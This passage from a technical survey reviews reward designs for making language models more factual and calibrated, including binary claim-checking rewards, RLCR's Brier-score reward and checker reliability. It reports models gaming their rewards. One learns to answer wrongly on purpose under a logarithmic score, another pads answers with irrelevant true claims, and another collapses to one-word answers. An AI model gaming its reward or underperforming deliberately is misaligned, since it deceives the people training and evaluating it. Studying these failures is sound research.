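| 95% | 77% | 46% | 21% |
| 80% | 33% | 4% | 0.1% |

Real errors probably cluster, which would make long answers somewhat safer than these figures suggest. Under the binary reward, a claim the model is sure of adds no risk, while a doubtful one can lower the expected reward a lot. The βℓ term penalises both equally if they are equally long. But the binary reward is the same for one false claim as for four, so once an answer contains an error, further errors go unpenalised.

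The reward for abstaining looks as if it could teach the model to abstain on every question. An answer with a 90% chance of passing earns 0.9 on average and "I don't know" earns 1, so answering matches abstaining only when the answer is certain to pass. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL term to keep the model answering. They also stop training if performance on any test of general ability falls by more than 10%. It probably helps that the original model rarely abstained. Correct answers and abstentions in the same group get the same advantage, so training at first reinforces many more correct answers than abstentions. Longer training might still end in abstention collapse, going by Che and colleagues' analysis of the KL term.

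The table compares the binary reward with one based on VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims and checks each against search results. All figures are for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers to ordinary user requests.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
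| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This is a much better tradeoff than Wang and colleagues' models made on supplied documents, but the original biographies were mostly false, so there was far more false content to remove.

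The model learned to abstain on 55% of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 27.5% of graduate-level science questions. Based on the published accuracies, only about 5% of the answers it withheld on PopQA and 17% of those it withheld on the science questions would have been right. When Chen and colleagues told the model to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

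The evidence on retained skills is slightly weaker than it looks, because a drop in those same skills triggers the stopping rule. The 4-billion-parameter model's average also fell, from 58.7 to 58.2. In one comparison, lowering the KL term's weight from 0.003 to 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers.

### Scoring the model's stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, leave the answer in place and train the model to report how likely it is to be right. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), gives

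y − (c − y)²

where y is again the correctness of the answer (1 or 0) and c the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. A wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, while one given with zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (c − p)²

This is highest when c equals p, as with Che and colleagues' reward. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns the following on average:

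| Stated confidence | 0% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

With truthful confidence the reward is p², so a better answer always earns more than a worse one. But the advantage is small on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from zero to 10% adds only 0.01 points, which may be one reason Che and colleagues' version gives correctness double weight.

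With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose, even though a correct answer still earns a point. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which the model had to predict random draws. Under the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer every time, while under the Brier score it was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, training with the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse, but rewarding calibration alone reduced accuracy to zero.

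For the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. They also trained a second model on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

| Training set and test | Usual reward: accuracy / calibration error | RLCR: accuracy / calibration error |
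|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 63.0% / 0.37 | 62.1% / 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other sets | 53.9% / 0.46 | 56.2% / 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of question | 72.9% / 0.26 | 72.7% / 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other sets | 52.5% / 0.49 | 50.9% / 0.25 |

*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, MIT EECS's account of the work, describes the improvement as a cut of up to 90% with no loss of accuracy. The cut is real on HotpotQA, but accuracy fell slightly in three of the four comparisons, and the model remained poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

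Low calibration error also doesn't mean that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that always reported its average accuracy on HotpotQA would have a calibration error near zero and an average Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, RLCR assigns higher confidence to the correct one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold would therefore remove many errors, but also a fair number of correct answers.

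Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger loss of accuracy in Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.0% after training with the usual reward and 32.8% with RLCR. That set has only 30 problems, and the averages over five mathematics sets were much closer (57.4% and 56.5%). To address the loss, they applied the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the confidence statement tokens. This gave 60.8% accuracy with slightly better calibration than RLCR.

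A different problem arises when the outcome is random, as in forecasting. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that reinforcement learning worsens the calibration of forecasts in practice, although in theory reporting the true probability should give the best expected Brier score.

### Cost, gaming and stability

Counting tokens takes almost no compute, and RLCR needs only the known correct answer. Checking open-ended text takes much more compute. Chen and colleagues ran four copies of a 32-billion-parameter model to check the output of an 8-billion-parameter one. They checked each response in a single pass, which was two to four times as fast as checking it claim by claim.

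A model can also exploit each reward. A length-scaled penalty favours short falsehoods, and a score based on the share of true claims favours safe generalities and true statements that don't answer the question. To discourage this, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds a bonus for the number of true claims and another for answers that a judge prefers, but the first bonus can itself reward padding.

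In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five factuality methods, including that one but not the binary reward or RLCR, by training the same model with each. None clearly beat the untrained model, except for one small gain and one misleading gain from a model that had learned to give one-word answers. They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the detail bonus, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. They call this reward hacking, but other models padded their biographies at least as often, so the result doesn't show that the reward caused the padding. The training runs were also smaller than the originals, so the findings are more a reason for caution about the published gains than a refutation of them.

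Unreliable checking is probably the biggest weakness of content-based rewards. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. In a sample that two people labelled, it correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. GRPO's normalisation can magnify this noise, just as it magnifies small differences in length.

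A binary score avoids the magnification but creates two other problems. If each of 15 claims has an 80% chance of passing, all eight rollouts in a group fail about 75% of the time, and the group provides no training signal. Mistaken rejections also act as a hidden length penalty. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, an entirely true answer passes 86% of the time with 5 claims but only 63% with 15.

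The binary reward reduces such mistakes by penalising only claims that the documents contradict. Wang and colleagues' checker also rejects claims that the documents don't mention, so it lets fewer obscure falsehoods through but discourages more true detail. Requiring support makes sense when the user has supplied a document, but is probably too strict for answers from general knowledge.

### Where a length term still helps

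Checks on the final answer don't cover a reasoning trace that repeats a paragraph 180 times, so a penalty or limit on the trace's length is still useful for reducing wasted computation. It also makes sense in mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check but the truth of each step often isn't.

A length term could also discourage padding and repetition. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a separate penalty for overlong answers alongside a factual checklist. The βℓ term would not discourage padding well, because it applies only to wrong answers, so a model could fill an entirely true answer with irrelevant facts without being penalised. A penalty against padding has to apply to true answers as well, and should start only beyond the length that a useful answer needs.

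On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR averaged 249 tokens per response, compared with 92 under the usual reward, largely because it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip that analysis, its responses shortened to 113 tokens and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A length penalty that started early enough to count those tokens would discourage the model from analysing its uncertainty.
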